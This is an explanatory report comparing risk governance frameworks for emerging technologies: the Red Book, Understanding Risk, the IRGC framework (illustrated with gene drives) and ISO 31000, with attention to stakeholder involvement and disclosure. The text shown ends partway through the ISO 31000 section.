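# Risk governance frameworks for emerging technologies: stakeholder involvement, transparency and risk appraisal, from the IRGC model to advanced AI

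## What risk governance is and why new technologies strain it

Risk governance is the set of institutions, rules and processes through which a society or an organisation identifies, assesses, judges, manages and communicates risks. It involves public authorities, companies, scientists, campaign groups and the people who would bear the harm. Risk management, which means choosing and carrying out measures against a risk, is one part of it. A risk governance framework sets out in writing the steps to follow, who is responsible for each and who takes part. Governments, standards organisations and companies have drawn up such frameworks for chemicals, nanomaterials, genetically modified crops and, more recently, advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

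### Basic terms

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) is a non-profit organisation that advises policymakers and regulators. Its *Introduction to the IRGC Risk Governance Framework* (IRGC, 2017) defines risk as the uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity or event for something that humans value. People may be unsure what will happen, how likely it is, how bad it would be, or where and when it would occur. The definition includes good outcomes, although most organisations look only at the bad ones. IRGC defines governance as the actions, processes, traditions and institutions through which people exercise authority and make collective decisions.

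A restaurant that cooks with peanuts illustrates the other terms. The peanut is the hazard, the thing that can do harm. Exposure is contact with the hazard, which depends on how many diners eat the dish, how much they eat, and whether traces reach other plates. Vulnerability is how badly that contact would affect a particular person. Most diners would hardly be affected, but one with an allergy could die. The restaurant can reduce the risk by dropping peanuts or using separate pans, and the allergic diner can reduce it by carrying adrenaline.

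A stakeholder is anyone who affects a risk or its management, or is affected by either. For the risk of an allergic reaction in a restaurant, the stakeholders include the cook, the owner, the supplier, the food inspector and the allergic diner, who has no formal say in how the kitchen works. Governance is the combination of food law, kitchen routine, inspections, menu labels and the diner's habit of asking about ingredients.

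### Assess, manage, communicate: the Red Book

In the classic approach to risk, experts assess how large a risk is, officials decide what to do, and somebody then explains the decision to the public. The best-known account of the scientific part is the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which people in the field call the Red Book. Congress requested the study during bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. It wanted to know whether agencies should separate scientific analysis from regulatory decisions, and whether a single organisation should do the analysis for all of them.

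The committee defined risk assessment as the use of facts to establish how exposure to a hazard affects health. Risk management was the weighing of policy options, where officials combine the assessment with engineering, economic, social and political considerations. An assessment has up to four steps:

1. Hazard identification: does this chemical cause this health effect?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the probability of the effect change with the amount of exposure?
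3. Exposure assessment: how much of the chemical do people encounter, before or after controls?
4. Risk characterisation: what kind of risk results, how large is it, and how uncertain is the estimate?

Assessors lack data at several points in these steps. They may know what a high dose does to laboratory animals but have to infer what a low dose does to people, and the answer depends partly on which mathematical model they pick. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted all federal agencies to settle them in advance, in uniform guidelines that left room for exceptional evidence. The National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) explains that without a settled policy, the choices fall to individual assessors, or to managers who may favor or oppose regulation for reasons unrelated to science.

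The National Research Council committee recommended a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management, but advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation. Such a move would make assessors less responsive to the agencies that needed their work. It would also leave the basic problem unsolved, which in the committee's view was that knowledge of the hazards was sparse and uncertain.

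### What *Understanding Risk* changed

Thirteen years later, another committee of the same Council returned to the last of the four steps. Its task was to find better ways to translate scientific assessments into a form decision-makers could use. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) concluded that translation was not enough, because a scientifically sound summary can still address the wrong question.

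Dioxin, a highly toxic group of industrial by-products, was one of its examples. In 1994 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed a $6 million reassessment of dioxin's health risks, with a 2,000-page supporting document, but scientists still disagreed about how dose relates to cancer. Resolving that dispute would have addressed only part of a decision about, say, a waste incinerator. An incinerator emits other chemicals too, and its neighbours may care more about property values, or about the fairness of adding another toxic site to a district that already has several.

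The committee therefore proposed combining analysis and deliberation throughout the process. Analysis uses rigorous, replicable expert methods to answer factual questions. In deliberation, officials, experts and affected people raise issues and come to understand them through discussion, reflection and persuasion. Deliberation determines what the analysts should study, their results change the discussion, and the cycle repeats.

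A negotiation over drinking water in 1992 and 1993 shows how this can work. Chlorine kills microbes in water but leaves potentially harmful by-products, and the EPA invited the interested parties to negotiate limits on these by-products. The negotiators found that they knew too little about the quality of untreated water in different regions to estimate the danger of disinfecting less. They proposed a provisional limit, a second rule requiring large water suppliers to collect the missing data, and a date for reconsidering the limit.

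The National Academies committee still saw a use for the distinction between assessment and management, for instance in shielding scientists from political pressure, but objected to a rigid version. Values enter an assessment early, through the choice of which harms to count, and later calculation cannot remove them. For example, a 30 per cent lifetime cancer risk to one person and a 15 per cent risk to each of two people both come to an expected 0.3 cancers, but no analysis can establish which is worse.

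The evidence that narrow assessments can fail is stronger than the evidence that deliberation repairs them. The National Academies committee acknowledged that nobody had carefully evaluated many of its examples, and that there was no clear definition of success. Bradbury (1998), in *Expanding the Rationale for Analysis and Deliberation*, accepted the criticism that the committee had not fully explained how deliberation between citizens and scientists makes better science. The committee also thought extensive participation was worth the cost only occasionally, and that standard procedures were good enough for many repeated decisions, such as renewing a discharge permit.

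### Why new technologies strain the sequence

Assessing a risk before managing it makes sense when assessors have evidence to work with. IRGC describes conventional risks as those with a well-known probability distribution over a limited range of harms. Car accidents come close to this, since analysts can count past crashes. A new technology has little or no accident record, and a short record is nearly useless for estimating the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 99 per cent. If the annual risk is instead 1 in 100, that chance is still about 90 per cent, so a clean ten-year record hardly helps analysts tell which risk they face.

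Developers may hold much of the existing knowledge about a new technology. Independent toxicologists can buy saccharin and test it, but the company developing a new product may hold the design, the test results and the only working versions. An authority then depends for its evidence on a company that stands to lose from an unfavourable finding.

The way benefits are distributed also makes risks hard to govern. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how the benefits of an innovation are typically concrete, immediate and private, while its harms are diffuse, delayed and shared. The people who gain are therefore often not the people at risk, and the two groups can reasonably disagree about whether the benefits justify the risks. More expertise does not necessarily resolve such disagreements. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*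 (1989) recounts Dorothy Nelkin's studies of disputes over a nuclear plant in New York State and a runway in Boston. Nelkin found that people trusted the experts who supported their own position.

Timing also makes new technologies hard to govern. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma, or dilemma of control. Genus and Stirling quote and re-examine his account in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, society could still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow" because companies have invested, customers have changed their habits, and both will resist.

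Assessing a risk fully before deciding what to do about it can take so long that there is no longer a real choice. *Understanding Risk* describes a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, where the definitive risk analysis had to wait for test burns in the finished plant. Residents who opposed the incinerator feared that by then too much money would have been invested for the government to refuse it, whatever the tests showed.

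The dilemma is a tendency, and there are good counterexamples. *Social Control of Technological Risks* offers three groups of them:

- Some technologies are new but do harm in familiar ways, through known pollutants or energy use, and regulators already have the tools.
- Nuclear power and civil aviation are complex and hard to analyse, but relatively few, competent organisations run them, engineers can build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict control in principle.
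- Risky scientific research often depends on public funders, who can pause it, as happened with early work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

The author admits that some of this success may be luck, especially in research with a very small or unknowable chance of catastrophe.

Technologies have been harder to control when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm after a product was already in wide use, as with ozone-depleting chemicals. They have also been harder to control when the harm depends mostly on how people use them, or when one name covers a loose collection of activities. The article's examples of such collections include genetically modified organisms, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. A rule based on the name can restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

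As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge concluded that society should make decisions it can correct later, rather than try to predict better. His advice included keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised infrastructure. The provisional limit in the drinking water negotiation follows the same logic, since the parties planned from the start to revise it.

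### Three reasons to involve stakeholders

The National Academies committee adopted a later classification by Fiorino, who divided the reasons for broad participation into substantive (better knowledge), normative (fairness) and instrumental (acceptance).

Knowledge improves when it draws on people who see things that specialists miss. During the AIDS epidemic, activists and doctors who ran clinical trials pressed the US Food and Drug Administration to approve new drugs faster. The agency resisted at first, but re-examination showed that some assumptions behind its caution with other drugs did not necessarily hold for AIDS, and it introduced faster protocols for certain situations.

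The fairness argument holds even when participants contribute no new facts, because government should have the consent of the governed and people have a right to a meaningful part in public decisions. When California ranked its environmental risks in the early 1990s, participants asked for a committee on environmental justice. Its members objected that ranking risks by size overlooked communities that bore a disproportionate share of them, and the project then paid more attention to how risks were distributed.

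Acceptance is the hope that people will trust a decision more if they had a part in it. New Jersey officials held public meetings and surveyed residents about their concerns before dropping baits containing rabies vaccine from the air. Surveys after the trial found broad support for it, but support had been wide beforehand, so the case is weak evidence that consultation produced it. Fiorino also reports Robert Reich's warning that public deliberation may create controversy instead of reducing it.

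In practice the three reasons lead to different procedures. An authority that wants only acceptance can consult people after it has decided, and treat a lack of objections as success. One that wants better knowledge has to listen before its analysts decide which questions to study. If the aim is fairness, objections must be able to change the outcome. According to an essay from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), institutions too often treat inclusion as a "bolt-on" to expert assessment, when it should also improve decisions.

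The word "engagement" can hide these differences. Rowe and Frewer, in *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms*, therefore sort exercises by the direction in which information flows. It flows from the organiser to the public in public communication, from the public to the organiser in consultation, and both ways in participation.

### Public and regulatory disclosure

Stakeholders can contribute little if they do not know what the developer or the authority knows. Information can be published for everyone (public disclosure), like the allergen list on the restaurant's menu, or given only to an authority (regulatory disclosure), like the supplier invoices and cleaning logs that the inspector examines.

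Disclosure to a regulator can include trade secrets, or details that would help someone misuse a product, so a company can be more complete. But everyone else has to rely on the regulator's competence and independence. Publication lets outside researchers, journalists and affected people check the company's claims, but the company may write more guardedly because it knows competitors and lawyers will also read what it publishes. A law can combine the two by requiring a full file for the regulator and a summary for the public.

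A confidential file may improve an authority's knowledge, but it does little for fairness, because people also have a claim to know the reasons for a decision that affects them. The National Academies committee traced this idea in US law to the Freedom of Information Act. The Red Book committee had already asked agencies to write down why they chose one inference over another, so that scientists and the public could review the choice.

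### Four questions for any framework

Frameworks for quite different technologies become comparable when one puts the same four questions to each.

1. How do the people responsible appraise the risk? They may study physical harm alone, or also what people fear and value, and they need some way of proceeding when data are missing.
2. Whom do they hear, and when? A hearing before the experts frame the problem gives stakeholders more influence than one after the draft decision.
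3. What must developers and authorities disclose, and to whom?
4. Who decides which risks are tolerable, and does the decision bind anyone? A licensing authority can refuse a product. A company that follows a voluntary standard such as ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management, sets its own limit and can later change it.

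## The IRGC framework, step by step

A team of risk experts under Ortwin Renn, a sociologist at the University of Stuttgart, wrote the framework as a white paper, which IRGC published in 2005. Renn (2008) reprinted the main text in *White Paper on Risk Governance* and offered it as a "default option" that users can and should deviate from where a case requires it. IRGC's revised introduction, issued in 2017, is much shorter. It keeps the white paper's steps, adds examples, and lists each step's typical failures, which IRGC calls governance deficits. The framework is voluntary, and an agency or company can adopt all of it or only the parts it finds useful.

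The IRGC framework has four steps. People first agree on what the problem is (pre-assessment). They then gather knowledge about the harm and about people's concerns (appraisal), judge whether the risk is worth taking (characterisation and evaluation), and choose and carry out measures (management). Communication, stakeholder engagement and attention to context belong to every step. Renn presents the order as logical rather than chronological. In a crisis, managers may have to act before anyone has assessed the risk.

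| Step | Inputs | Output | Failures on IRGC's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-assessment | Stakeholders' views, early warnings, existing laws, scientific conventions | A scope and a plan for the appraisal | Missed warnings; wrong scope; conflicting views of the problem; no awareness of a possible extreme event |
| Appraisal: risk assessment | Data on hazard, exposure and vulnerability | An estimate of harm and likelihood, with a level of confidence | No suitable method; scarce data; misuse of advanced tools such as big data analysis |
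| Appraisal: concern assessment | Surveys, focus groups, hearings, economic analysis | An account of what people value and fear, and how they may react | Misunderstood biases; low confidence in the data; too little attention to some groups |
| Characterisation and evaluation | Both assessments, plus social values and economic and political considerations | A verdict: acceptable, tolerable or intolerable | Neglect of the appraisal; exclusion of stakeholders; indecision; hidden trade-offs or agendas; a verdict that soon loses its relevance |
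| Management | The verdict and a range of options | Measures, people to carry them out, and results from monitoring | Nobody legally responsible; decision-makers who do not feel the consequences; hasty or late decisions; unfair distribution of risks; poor implementation; refusal to revisit a decision |

Gene drives, which IRGC used as a worked example in 2017, show what the steps involve. In sexually reproducing species, most genes have a 50 per cent chance of passing to each offspring. A gene drive is a genetic edit that raises this chance, so that a new trait can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives in mosquitoes to rid whole regions of malaria.

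### Pre-assessment: agreeing on the problem

People have to decide what counts as the risk before anyone measures it. In Renn's example of food, consumers may worry about artificial additives, manufacturers about germs that grow when customers store food badly, and environmental groups about industrial as opposed to organic food. Testing additives for toxicity would address only the consumers' worry.

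The questions that IRGC sets for this step include:

- What are the risks and opportunities, and over what area and period?
- Who are the stakeholders, how do they define the problem, and how much power does each have?
- Which laws already apply?
- Are there signs that something has already gone wrong?
- Do scientists have suitable methods, or do they need new ones?

This step also includes early warning. Renn cites the tsunami disaster in Asia, where a warning system could have been built, but no one had decided to install and use one. Organisers also screen the risk, deciding how much assessment it needs and who should handle it.

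Finally, they choose scientific conventions, such as what counts as an adverse effect, or how to combine early deaths, late deaths and chronic illness on one scale. The Red Book committee wanted conventions of this kind settled in advance. Renn adds that risk managers and interested parties should know the conventions and understand the reasons for them.

For gene drives, IRGC wants scientists and regulators to work together at this stage and to be clear about which rules would apply. The choice of problem matters because biologists could use the same technique against malarial mosquitoes, invasive species or pesticide resistance, and these uses differ in who benefits and which ecosystems change.

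### Appraisal: physical harm and people's concerns

In the risk assessment, natural scientists and engineers estimate the physical harm, much as in the Red Book. They ask how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the damage could be, which chains of events could cause it, and how reliable the data are.

Renn lists five ways to obtain a probability. Assessors can use the past record of an activity, combine the failure rates of a system's parts, look for statistical links between exposure and harm, ask experts for estimates, or work through scenarios. For an untried technology, they depend heavily on experts and scenarios. IRGC therefore suggests scenarios for gene drives, where one fear is that an edited gene will set off a cascade of damage in connected ecosystems. Assessors would also need to know whether the edit affects only the target gene and whether a later edit could overwrite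 it.

Where numbers are available, Renn recommends a loss exceedance curve, which shows the probability that losses will exceed each possible amount. For example, if a dam has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 million of damage and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $100 million instead, the chance of losing more than $5 million is 1.1 per cent and the chance of losing more than $50 million is 0.1 per cent. The expected loss of $200,000 a year doesn't show that a $100 million loss is possible. Renn's own example is earthquake damage to homes in Seattle, with a band around the curve to show the analysts' uncertainty. He values the method partly because experts have to state their assumptions.

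In the concern assessment, social scientists and economists study what stakeholders believe, value and fear about the risk. They use surveys, focus groups, economic models and structured hearings. They look at familiarity, dread, fairness, people's sense of control and their trust in the institutions in charge. They also ask whether the risk is likely to provoke protest, since protest has harmful effects of its own.

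On public perception, IRGC's position is that every group has the same right to raise a concern, while people with the relevant knowledge should measure how far an activity affects it. For example, many people will accept a higher risk if they control it themselves, and an economist should not dismiss that preference as a mistake. But a widespread suspicion that a substance causes cancer does not replace a study of whether it does. Renn rejects both the view of some writers that only the experts' estimate counts and officials should correct everyone else, and the opposite view that scientific estimates deserve no special standing in a negotiation.

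An authority can assess people's concerns without giving them any say in the decision. Renn separates concern assessment from stakeholder involvement, which he recommends at this stage only where it would improve the quality of the assessments. An authority could therefore satisfy this step by surveying villagers about gene drives and writing a careful report on their fears, without inviting any of them to a meeting.

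IRGC's main evidence for combining the two assessments comes from the North Sea herring fishery. Regulators ignored signs of low stocks before the fishery collapsed in 1975. When the signs returned in 1995, regulators quickly imposed quotas, considering both the fish and the fishermen's concerns. Stocks recovered by 2003 without a closure. Regulators had also learned from the earlier collapse, so it is unclear from this case how much the concern assessment contributed.

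### Characterisation and evaluation: reaching a verdict

Scientists next summarise the evidence: how large the risk is, how uncertain, what people think of it, and what might reduce it. Renn calls this risk characterisation. In risk evaluation, decision-makers bring in values. They consider whether society needs the technology, whether there is a safer substitute, and how the benefits compare with the risk. IRGC gives them three possible verdicts:

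- **Acceptable:** no risk reduction is necessary. IRGC's example is the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with network connections, because users put convenience ahead of security and privacy.
- **Tolerable:** the benefits make the risk worth taking, provided that someone reduces it. Nuclear power has this status in countries that continue to build plants.
- **Intolerable:** no measure would make the risk worth taking. In 2017 many countries took this view of gene editing in human embryos, although a British authority had licensed some research.

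Renn presents the verdicts in a traffic-light diagram that plots probability against severity and has green, yellow and red zones. He gives no numbers for the boundaries and calls drawing them one of the most difficult tasks in risk governance. The UK Health and Safety Executive developed a procedure that compares chemical risks with one another. Some Swiss cantons convened round tables of industry, officials, environmentalists and neighbours.

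It is also unclear whose judgment counts. IRGC refers to the decision-maker and the stakeholders, but in its Internet of Things example it infers acceptance from what users do, even though hackers can also harm people who never chose to buy the device.

Some disputes about a verdict concern the meaning of a result. For example, if electromagnetic radiation increases brain activity, people may disagree about whether that is harm or just a bodily response. Renn calls this interpretative ambiguity and leaves it mainly to experts. In other disputes, people agree on the facts but not on the values. The statistics on bicycle helmets are fairly clear, yet some governments let cyclists choose whether to wear one and others do not. Renn calls this normative ambiguity and wants risk managers to organise a discussion of the values.

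IRGC reaches no verdict on gene drives. It expects stakeholders to weigh the trade-offs and agree on rules for research, testing and release. It also calls for public discussion, safety features and work on the uncertainties. The example therefore lists tasks but does not show the framework resolving a hard case.

### Separate owners and shared steps

IRGC wants different people to be responsible for appraisal and for management. Assessors who also had to defend a policy might adjust their estimates to suit it, and managers might present a political choice as a scientific one. IRGC expects the separation to make both activities more objective and accountable.

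Assessors and managers share responsibility for pre-assessment, for characterisation and evaluation, and for the cross-cutting work. During pre-assessment, managers have to explain what they need to know. Later, when they evaluate the risk together, assessors have to explain how much the evidence can support.

Renn would let assessors lead the verdict when a risk is complex but little uncertainty or disagreement remains, and managers when the uncertainties are large and people interpret the results very differently. He insists on distinguishing evidence from values, but takes no position on whether separate organisations must handle them. American regulators tended to combine characterisation and evaluation in one organisation, while European regulators tended to separate them, particularly for food.

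### Management: choosing measures and revising them

Managers abandon or replace an intolerable activity where they can. If a risk is acceptable, they leave any further reduction to private initiative. Most of their work concerns tolerable and disputed risks. They can avoid a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else (for instance, through insurance), or knowingly keep it.

Renn suggests eight criteria for comparing the options: effectiveness, efficiency, side effects, sustainability, fairness, legal and political feasibility, ethical acceptability and public acceptance. The criteria often conflict, since an effective measure may burden some people unfairly. Experts should supply evidence on how each option performs, and politically legitimate decision-makers should set the weight of each criterion.

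Some risks also depend on what others do. An airline with strict security is still exposed to other carriers' lax security, so it has less reason to invest in its own. Renn suggests government standards, enforced through third-party inspections and private insurance.

After the decision, people have to carry it out, monitor the results and reconsider it if conditions change. IRGC recommends planned adaptive regulation, in which regulators schedule a review when they write a rule, monitor how well it works, and fund research to inform the review. This applies Collingridge's advice to make correctable decisions to regulation. US air quality standards and the European Medicines Agency's adaptive licensing of new drugs are examples, but in 2017 IRGC found that regulators still rarely combined all three steps.

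Gene drives are a hard test of that advice. Suppose that a drive works perfectly, carriers survive and breed as well as other animals, and mating is random. The share of the relevant gene copies without the edit then squares in each generation. If 1 per cent of copies carry the edit at the start, the share without it falls from 0.99 to about 0.98, then 0.96, and after seven generations about 72 per cent of copies carry the edit. A small release may spread widely, so a scheduled review could come too late. IRGC wants adaptive rules in place before any release into the open environment, and managers would also want a proven way to overwrite the edit.

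### Who takes part, and how the type of risk decides it

IRGC classifies risks as simple, complex, uncertain or ambiguous. The labels describe the state of knowledge about a risk, so a simple risk can still be large. Car accidents kill many people, but they are a simple risk because analysts understand the causes and few people dispute that accidents are bad.

The dominant character of a risk determines the management strategy and who takes part. IRGC depicts the growing range of participants as an escalator. The table combines IRGC's scheme with the measures and purposes that Renn describes.

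| Dominant character | Management strategy | Typical measures | Who takes part | Purpose of the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Routine-based | Technical standards, labels, risk-benefit analysis | Regulators and industry experts | Apply existing routines |
| Complex | Risk-informed and robustness-focused | Expert consensus, safety factors, backup devices | Regulators, industry experts and external scientists | Find the best estimate of the risk |
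| Uncertain | Precaution-based and resilience-focused | Containment, small reversible steps, flexible emergency plans | Regulators, industry experts, external scientists and affected stakeholders | Decide how much uncertainty to accept for a given benefit |
| Ambiguous | Discourse-based | Citizen panels, consensus conferences, conflict resolution | Regulators, industry experts, external scientists, affected stakeholders and civil society | Find common values, or at least mutual tolerance |

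Robustness is protection against a known threat. For example, regulators set exposure limits with a safety factor, normally 10 to 100 for workers and 100 to 1,000 for the public, because some people are more sensitive than others. Resilience is the ability to cope with surprises. A city that draws its water from several sources is more resilient than one with a single reservoir, whatever causes a source to fail.

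At the lowest level of the escalator, which covers simple risks, Renn's text includes immediately exposed individuals in the discussion, but the diagram shows only regulators and industry experts. An authority that relied on the diagram could set a rule for factory workers without talking to any of them.

Most risks fall into more than one category. Gene drives are uncertain because nobody can reliably predict how ecosystems will respond, and they are also ambiguous if people disagree about whether to alter wild species at all. A regulator who saw only the uncertainty would consult experts and affected stakeholders. If the regulator also saw the ambiguity, they would invite civil society too, and would have to ask whether the dispute is about risk or about the kind of future people want.

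### Communication, engagement and context

In Renn's account of risk communication, experts first tried to teach the public about probabilities, then to persuade it, and later accepted that they also had something to learn. IRGC wants two-way communication from pre-assessment onwards, including between assessors and managers. The communication failures it lists include one-way information, overly technical language, silence about uncertainty, and treating people's concerns as irrational.

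The 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, shows what can go wrong. Six days earlier, seven members of a national risk commission met local officials to discuss weeks of minor tremors. By IRGC's account, the scientists told the officials that the evidence was uncertain. The authorities then urged residents to stay calm, saying the scientists had concluded that no major earthquake was imminent. The commission members received jail terms for manslaughter, but courts had cleared the scientists by 2015.

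Renn's conditions for stakeholder engagement are that politics, business, science and civil society should all have representatives, who help to frame the problem and get an equal chance to speak. Their discussion should also be clearly connected to the political decision. IRGC gives shale gas in Germany as an example of neglected engagement. Operators underestimated the need to involve local communities before test drilling, the communities mobilised against the projects, and the operators cancelled their plans.

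Context includes institutions' ability to carry out the framework. Renn illustrates this with a mathematical analogy in which an institution's assets are the sum of its rules, resources and knowledge, multiplied by its ability to combine them. If that ability is zero, the rest is useless. A regulator with good laws and skilled staff may still fail because the people who spot a danger never speak to those who can act on it.

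Political culture also affects how readily officials involve stakeholders. In an adversarial system, groups compete openly and use scientific evidence to support their positions, so officials have to involve them. In what Renn calls a fiduciary system, a small circle of trusted patrons decides on behalf of the public, and involving stakeholders may look like weakness. An authority in such a system can adopt IRGC's terms much more easily than its escalator of stakeholder involvement.

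### Transparency without disclosure duties

Transparency is the first principle of good governance listed in IRGC's 2017 text. The text also lists a lack of transparency as a failure of evaluation, when decision-makers hide trade-offs or experts have hidden agendas. IRGC asks for communication that is "as open, transparent and inclusive as possible", but transparency is not a step with its own output. IRGC does not specify a file that a developer must publish, a deadline, or an authority that must receive the test results. It tells communicators to ask how to deal with confidential and sensitive information, and leaves the answer to them.

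Renn is more specific about what people should learn. He wants openness about the conventions and subjective judgements behind an assessment, and a full explanation of any value judgements. He also thinks communicators should answer what people want to know, rather than decide what they need to know. Still, an outsider cannot use any of this to demand a document. A company developing a gene drive could hold workshops, survey residents and publish a summary while withholding its ecological data. Critics could call that a governance deficit, but it would not break any rule of the framework.

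### Additions for emerging risks

IRGC defines emerging risks as new risks, or familiar ones that appear in new conditions, such as malaria in northern regions. People may not understand these risks well enough to develop management options with confidence, so IRGC advises managers to focus on detecting and analysing their triggers early. Its *Emerging Risk Governance Guidelines* (2015) expand the framework for such risks. IRGC's earlier *Risk Governance Deficits* (2010) includes "acting in the face of the unexpected" in its numbered list of deficits.

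Klinke and Renn revised the model itself in 2012. According to IRGC, they made it more adaptive and gave it four functions:

- carrying out the steps consistently, as a cycle;
- coping with vulnerabilities that arise from different degrees of uncertainty;
- adapting institutions in response to actual or expected consequences, which may also change the estimate of the risk;
- making the governance system itself resilient, so that it keeps working when something disrupts it.

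In 2005 Renn applied resilience mainly to whatever a hazard might damage, such as a building or an ecosystem. The revised framework makes a significant addition by requiring the governance system, including the regulator, to be resilient too. If a gene drive spread further than expected, the agency in charge would have to update its estimate, change its rules and keep monitoring, possibly during a political crisis.

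### Objections to the model

Whoever classifies a risk influences who is consulted about it. The foreword to the European Commission's *Goverscience Seminar on Inclusive Risk Governance* (2009) states that "defining risk is an expression of power". An agency that calls a risk complex, for example, can limit the discussion to experts, whereas calling it ambiguous brings in civil society.

Renn proposes a screening board of assessors, managers and key stakeholders, which would classify a risk before assessment and could reclassify it later. If the board cannot agree, he suggests a worst-case analysis of how well people could monitor the risk and remove its source. The board is a useful safeguard, but somebody has to appoint it. Renn also reserves the word "stakeholders" for organised groups, so people without an organisation may be absent when the board decides whether to hear them. IRGC's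 2017 version makes the timing less clear because it places the characterisation of knowledge after the appraisal. Assessors can then classify the risk with better information, but by that point it is too late to change who contributed to the appraisal.

Marjolein van Asselt, who reviewed the framework with fellow risk scholar Ragnar Löfstedt, criticised the link between types of risk and types of discussion as too rigid. Renn replied that the scheme describes ideal cases and offers only general orientation. This flexibility is reasonable because most risks mix several types, but it also makes it easier for a reluctant authority to ignore the escalator.

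Another objection is that inclusive processes can stall. Renn concedes that agreement becomes harder as the number of participants and viewpoints grows, and that some participants may benefit if the process collapses. IRGC lists "paralysis by analysis" as a failure. It responds by matching participation to the type of risk, so that a routine safety device doesn't require a citizens' panel. Renn adds that organisers should agree on rules against obstruction and treat participants' time as a scarce resource.

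Broad participation does not always cause delay. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, two years after scientists identified what was damaging the ozone layer in 1985, and IRGC credits the involvement of industry, scientists and politicians. However, the parties had fairly clear evidence of a shared danger. Renn accepts that trust and consensus are easier to achieve locally, where participants know each other, than on complex global issues. The argument that broad participation need not cause delay is therefore weakest for ambiguous global risks, for which IRGC recommends the widest participation.

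Experts and members of the public may also disagree about whether a risk is ambiguous. Renn draws on Andy Stirling, co-author of the article on the Collingridge dilemma, for the idea that people can dispute the justification, severity or wider meaning of a threat. But Renn's own definition covers only different legitimate interpretations of *accepted* assessment results, and many disputes begin because people do not accept the results. IRGC uses genetically modified crops as its example of ambiguity, yet it also reports that the public distrusted the companies' evidence. Experts who consider the data sound may then see only a misinformed public, while opponents see a conflict about values and about who produced the data.

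Renn addresses this by letting a risk fall into several categories at once. He lists the long-term effects of releasing modified species under uncertainty, and modified food under normative ambiguity. Where both evidence and values are in dispute, assessors should look for common ground on the evidence while managers seek agreement on the values. This works if each side treats the other's interpretation as legitimate. The framework does not provide an independent party to settle cases where they do not.

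### What the applications show

Many organisations have drawn on the framework, including, according to IRGC, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the US Department of Homeland Security and the European Commission. An EU research project adapted it for the European Food Safety Authority, and the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended it for nanotechnology. This shows that officials find the concepts useful, but not that the framework improves their decisions.

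*Global Risk Governance* (Renn and Walker, 2008) collects seven case studies: genetically modified crops, nature-based tourism, *Listeria* bacteria in raw-milk cheese, a dam-like barrage on Japan's Nagara River, the food contaminant acrylamide in Germany, energy security in the Baltic region, and nanotechnology. IRGC concluded from these and other applications that the framework is a worthwhile basis for diagnosing governance deficits and is flexible enough for very different issues. The range of subjects supports the claim about flexibility.

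The evidence that the framework works in practice is much weaker. The Nagara River study applies the framework to a conflict that had already taken place. This can show that the categories fit the events, but not that officials would have done better by using them at the time. To test that, researchers would need to compare similar decisions made with and without the framework. The book is also part of IRGC's own series, and five of the seven case studies have at least one author who sat on IRGC's Scientific and Technical Council.

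The editors included criticism of the framework. Löfstedt and van Asselt called for further simplification and some rethinking, and the closing chapter by Renn and Walker discusses the need for a simpler risk evaluation. Some of the praise in the book came from people who had not yet used the framework. In his foreword, Peter Sutherland, head of risk at Insurance Australia Group, welcomed the distinction between simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous risks and looked forward to "road-testing" some of the concepts at his company.

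## Management standards: ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST AI framework

IRGC wrote its framework for societies that face a shared risk. Companies, hospitals and government departments more often manage their own risks with a management standard, a published guide that any organisation can adopt. The most general is ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. The current edition, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), is 16 pages long and covers any type of risk in any sector. Organisations cannot get certified for following it, but ISO suggests that auditors use it as a benchmark.

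### Risk as an effect on objectives

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be good, bad or both. If a company plans to launch a product in March, its risk management should cover both the possible bankruptcy of a supplier, which could delay the launch, and the possible failure of a competitor, which could double the product's sales. The definition lets a board discuss a fire, a lawsuit and a missed opportunity in one process, alongside the plans they would affect.

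IRGC's definition covers anything that humans value, whereas under ISO 31000 the objectives are the organisation's own. Harm to an outsider clearly counts if the organisation has made that person's safety an objective, or if the harm would lead to a fine or lost custom for the organisation. Otherwise, it is less clear that the harm counts. ISO defines stakeholders broadly, including people who only perceive themselves to be affected, and advises managers to consider their views, but managers decide how much weight to give those views.

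### The ISO 31000 process

The process in ISO (2018) has five main stages, and managers may go back and forth between them:

1. Scope, context and criteria: managers decide which activity they are examining and study the laws, people and resources that affect it. They also set risk criteria, which state how much risk of what type the organisation may take, and how to measure it.
2. Identification: they look for anything that could help or hinder the objectives, whether or not they control its source.
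3. Analysis: they study causes, likelihood, consequences and existing controls, and say how confident they are. Severe but very uncertain events are hard to quantify, so ISO suggests combining several techniques.
4. Evaluation: they compare the analysis with the criteria. They may then do nothing, consider treatment, analyse further, keep the existing controls or reconsider the objectives.
5. Treatment: they choose measures, carry them out, check the effect and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, they treat it again.

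Communication, consultation, monitoring and reporting continue throughout. Top management is accountable for the whole process and names "risk owners", who have the authority to manage particular risks.

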